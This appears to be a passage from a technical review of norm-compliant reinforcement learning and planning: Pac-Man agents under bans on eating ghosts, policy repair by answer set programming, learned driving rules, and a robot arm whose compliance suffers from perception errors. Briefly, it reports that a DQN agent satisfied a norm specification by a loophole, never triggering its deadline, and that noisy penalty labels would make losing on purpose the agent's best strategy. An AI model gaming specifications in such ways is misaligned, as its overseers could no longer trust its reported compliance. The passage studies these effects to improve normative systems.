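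With only the ban in force, agents using either method ate less than one ghost in 100 games. Their average scores of 869 and 839 are good, given that they include lost games and that the highest possible score without eating ghosts is 995.

PPO scored much lower than DQN when eating blue ghosts was permitted, because it ate only 0.73 of them per game, compared with DQN's 1.90. Leaving them alone violated no norm. Neufeld and colleagues think the features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart, the same problem Neufeld had in 2022.

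When the ban and the duty to eat conflict, the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost, and PPO came close. DQN failed. It violated the duty to eat in 40.6% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9.3%. In the remaining games, at least half, it did neither, which is possible only if its score never reached 100 and the deadline never arrived. This is a gap in the norm, because the specification counts these games as compliant, as it does a merchant's journey that ends before sunset.

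The contrary-to-duty obligation worked well. PPO failed to stop after only about three in every 1,000 ghosts it ate, and DQN always stopped.

The search for penalties was less reliable. For the duty to eat combined with a ban on orange ghosts only, the penalties it chose led DQN to violate the duty 0.173 times and the ban 0.206 times per game. An alternative set of penalties reduced these rates to 0.078 and 0.052, with a slightly lower game score, and was clearly better by the researchers' measure ζ. One likely reason the search chose worse penalties is that it judged each set by only five policies, and training results vary.

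When DQN learned from images, it ate only nine ghosts in 10,000 games under the full ban on eating ghosts. With blue ghosts permitted, it ate about one orange ghost every ten games, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are harder to tell apart. It did not learn to handle the conflict between the ban and the duty to eat. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the moves that caused it, which makes the connection hard to learn.

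Even in these tests, the labels that triggered penalties came from the game and were always correct. Neufeld and colleagues warn that a labelling function with errors would lead to undeserved and missed punishments. Suppose the labels wrongly report an eaten ghost at one step in 100, and the penalty is 1,637, the value the search chose for the ban. False reports would then take about 16 points a step from the agent on average, or 1,637 over a game of 100 steps. Winning such a game without eating ghosts earns 950 points, so the agent would do better to let a ghost catch it at once and lose 500.

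### Repairing a policy after training

Sometimes people notice only after training an agent that they need another norm. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining takes time, and the car may have to stay in use meanwhile. Adam and Eiter propose a "policy fix", a plan that departs from the learned policy to avoid violations.

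Let p(s) be the penalty for a violation in state s. From time t onwards, a policy fix is a policy π′ that achieves the minimum in

min over π′ of max over paths σ of Σ p(s), summed over the states of σ after t.

The maximum covers every path that could result from following π′, so the fix minimises the worst-case total penalty. If several policies tie, the program chooses the one closest to the agent's ranking of actions by Q-value. Since planning to the end of a task would take too long, the program looks only k steps ahead and then plans again.

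The planner uses answer set programming. One part of the program proposes a series of actions, and another checks that those actions avoid violations whatever the environment does. In Adam and Eiter's game *Gardener*, an agent crosses a grid and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. Plants stay put but frogs move at random, so the program has to check every move a frog could make.

If a frog might step into the agent's path, the plan that is safest in the worst case may never reach the target. In their experiments, Adam and Eiter therefore subtract the penalty from the expected reward, so that a large enough gain can justify a risk.

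The normative supervisor is equivalent to this method with k = 1, where the agent looks only one step ahead, so comparing values of k shows how much looking further ahead helps. On grids of 100 by 100 cells with 1,000 plants, an agent without the norm killed an average of 11.2 plants. With k = 1 it killed 6.0, and with k = 6 and a wider view of the surrounding cells it killed 2.7. The longer lookahead and wider view together prevented more than half of the violations that remained with k = 1.

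Frogs made planning slower. On grids with 250 plants and 250 frogs, the agent killed 6.8 living things without the norm and 1.5 with it at k = 6, but each step took about 1.4 seconds. Widening the view from three cells to five raised the time per step to 6.5 seconds and brought no improvement.

In Pac-Man, looking further ahead made less difference to compliance. In a large maze with four ghosts, the agent ate 2.28 ghosts a game without the norm, 0.09 with k = 1 and 0.03 with k = 6. Its win rate, however, rose from 78% to 88%. No configuration needed more than 54 milliseconds per plan on average, which is fast enough for the game.

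Adam and Eiter also tested the method on a simulated network router. One norm forbade the router to store low-priority content for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade it to delete high-priority content less than 20 steps old. Across five scenarios, violations fell from 5,577 to 458. In one scenario the router still broke the second norm 88 times, because more high-priority content arrived than it could store. The router's original policy was a standard rule that deletes the least recently used item, so the method can also correct policies that were not learned.

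A policy fix requires a model of the environment, and the published version covers only maintenance norms, which apply at every moment. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) built such fixes into the training of a neural-network policy. In the next table, Neufeld and colleagues compare their bolts with the results Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published for both methods.

| Method | Ban on all ghosts: violations / score | Blue ghosts permitted: violations / score |
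|---|---|---|
| Bolts with DQN | 0.009 / 869 | 0.053 / 1,214 |
| Bolts with PPO | 0.005 / 839 | 0.024 / 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 / 825 | 0.03 / 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 / 793 | 0.05 / 900 |

The bolts did best under the full ban. Results were mixed when blue ghosts were permitted, since OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than DQN and a higher score than PPO. The bolts had more training data, but each training step was faster because they needed no planner. A policy fix also works without retraining, an advantage these figures do not measure.

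#### Learning rules that people can read

Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, train a deep Q-network under rules that another program infers from expert drivers. When the network prefers an action the experts never took, that program looks for a general rule against it, such as "don't leave the road", and adds a penalty for breaking the rule. A person can read and correct the rule.

Newer rules carry larger penalties. In one example, a car first learns to stay on the road and later to avoid a pothole. The penalty for the pothole is larger, so the car leaves the road to go around it. This is the right exception here, but the order in which an agent learns rules is a poor guide to their importance. If the car learned these two rules in the opposite order, their priority would be reversed. Deane and Ray illustrate the method but don't report how often the car complied.

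### A robot arm that has to see the facts

Waldner and colleagues studied how a normative system performs when it has to rely on perception. Their simulated robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one without entering the centre cell.

The arm plans its moves instead of learning a policy from rewards, so this is not reinforcement learning. It does use a learned world model, which predicts the result of a possible push from a camera image. Small programs called probes then extract the cube's predicted position and the colour of a sign. The planner compares many series of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best series, and plans again.

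The laws are in defeasible deontic logic. The main ones, slightly simplified, are:

- ⇒O ¬in_cell(4): the cube must stay out of the centre, cell 4.
- sign(green) ⇒P in_cell(4): a green sign permits it to enter. This rule overrides the ban.
- sign(yellow) ⇒O in_yellow_cell: a yellow sign obliges it to visit a yellow cell.
- ⇒O ¬in_cell(4) ⊗ exit_cell(4): if it enters the centre illegally, it must leave.

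Under a constitutive rule, a cube in a yellow cell counts as having checked in. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red otherwise.

The rules are meant to stop the arm at a red sign, but they do so indirectly. One rule obliges the cube to be in the centre when the sign is red, which conflicts with the ban on entering it. Neither norm has priority, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted, and another rule forbids the cube to move whenever both permissions hold. A direct rule, sign(red) ⇒O ¬moving, would be much clearer, because the current rules seem to require the cube to be in the centre while also forbidding it.

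#### How often the arm complied

Waldner and colleagues compared several versions of the planner over 400 runs each. A version without laws reached the goal in 99.8% of runs but obeyed the law in about 11%. A "social" version, which discarded any push it predicted would be illegal, reached the goal in 66.2% of runs and obeyed the law in 64.7%. These two figures are close because an illegal move can turn the sign red and stop the arm.

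A third version accepted a violation if it brought the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal. The cube reached the goal in 95.8% of runs but stayed out of the centre in only 44.8%. A detour around the centre often adds more than 6.7 cm, so this threshold was too low to enforce the ban.

The social version also responded to the sign. When it had the chance to push the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time if entry was forbidden and 53.5% of the time if the sign permitted it.

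In another test, the researchers added a law while the arm was working, requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. The sign changed at the same moment, cancelling any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 114 of these the arm had moved it out by the next step. The arm returned the cube to its starting cell in 82.3% of all runs.

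Applying the laws took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per push, so the logic added almost nothing to the total time.

#### When the facts are wrong

The social version's compliance with its laws rose from 64.7% to 93% when the researchers gave it the cube's true position instead of the predicted one. They call this shortfall the grounding isomorphism gap. The 28.3-point difference reflects errors both in reading the cube's position and in predicting where a push would leave it, so better cameras alone might not remove it.

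The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average. In the worst 10% of cases the error was at least 6.7 cm, half the width of a cell, and in the worst 1% it was at least 19 cm. The program could therefore approve a push as legal when it would leave the cube in the centre.

The errors also triggered duties that should not have applied. On 129 occasions, the contrary-to-duty rule required the social version to leave the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not there. The arm therefore had to repair violations that had not occurred. The violation rate does not reveal this problem, because an unnecessary repair does not break the law.

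A safety margin helped with the first kind of error. When the program treated the cube as 4 cm larger on every side, compliance rose to 88.7% and the arm reached the goal more often. The margin cannot be much larger, because a 9 cm cube has only 4.3 cm of free space in a 13.3 cm cell. A margin of 19 cm, enough to cover all but the worst 1% of errors, would make every position on the grid illegal.

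#### When the meaning of a rule is unclear

Even with the correct facts, someone has to decide when the cube counts as "in" the centre. The cube could count as in the centre cell when any part of it overlaps the cell, or only when its own centre does. The ban could apply throughout each push or only while the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap. They applied each reading to the same runs and measured compliance with the ban on the centre cell alone.

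| What must stay out of the centre cell | No laws | Violations priced | Illegal pushes discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cube, throughout its path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| The whole cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| The cube's centre, throughout its path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| The cube's centre, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The choice of reading changes the last column by 32.3 percentage points, although the arm made the same movements. The three versions rank in the same order on every reading, so the finding that the laws improved compliance doesn't depend on this choice. The table doesn't show how the arm would have behaved if it had planned under the looser readings. It might have moved the cube closer to the boundary and crossed it more often.

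### Why these are constitutive failures

Both problems lie in the first stage of the two-stage calculation from input/output logic, out(Const, F), which uses constitutive norms to derive institutional facts from brute facts.

A perception error makes F wrong. If the program registers the cube as just outside the centre when it is inside, the constitutive stage classifies its position as legal, and the regulative stage then finds no violation. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is false because it starts from a false fact. The opposite error produces an unnecessary duty to leave.

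When a rule is unclear, F may be correct but Const is incomplete. The ban refers to in_cell(4), but no written norm determines which positions count as being in that cell, so an engineer decides this in the code. Waldner and colleagues place this gap at the other end of the process, where the program turns a legal conclusion into a limit on the planner. The same norm is missing there, because the program needs a norm that determines which positions count as being in the cell before it can forbid them.

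The safety margin also amounts to a change in the constitutive norm, since any position within 4 cm of the centre cell now counts as being inside it. The normative supervisor for Pac-Man similarly treated any move that might eat a ghost as eating one.

A wide definition suits a ban but not a duty to repair a violation, because the arm would receive even more false orders if the same margin triggered the duty to leave. A designer could use two constitutive norms, so that positions near the centre count as "possibly inside" for the ban, and only positions clearly within it count as "certainly inside" for the duty to leave.

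Waldner and colleagues recommend that each law come with the practical definition its authors had in mind, so that people can inspect and dispute the definition along with the rest of the law. For the largest perception errors, they suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a range of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

The program also logs which rule it applied and which facts it relied on. The researchers could separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning by comparing the log with the true positions. The comparison is easy in a simulation, where the true position is always available. An investigator studying a real accident would need some other record of where the cube was.

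The simulation made the task easier in other ways. The cube could not rotate, and the sign changed according to the cube's true position rather than the position estimated from the camera image. A physical robot would probably make more mistakes.

### Language-model agents

No one appears to have measured how often a language-model agent complies with a normative system of this kind. Engineers have proposed using a separate logic engine to check such an agent's tool use against permissions, prohibitions and duties, but they support these designs with worked examples, not compliance rates.

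Language models help people write the norms. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use them to translate legal texts into defeasible rules. Their program splits a text into short pieces, extracts the rules, and checks whether the results are well formed and make sense. The rules do not govern the language model's own behaviour.

Governing a language model would make the constitutive step harder. Suppose a hospital's assistant writes emails and must not reveal a patient's diagnosis. An email could reveal the diagnosis without naming the illness, for example by mentioning that the patient has started taking insulin. The system would need to recognise that this sentence counts as revealing a diagnosis before it could apply the ban. If another language model made that judgement, its mistakes would enter the legal reasoning as false facts,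 just as the robot's errors about the cube did.
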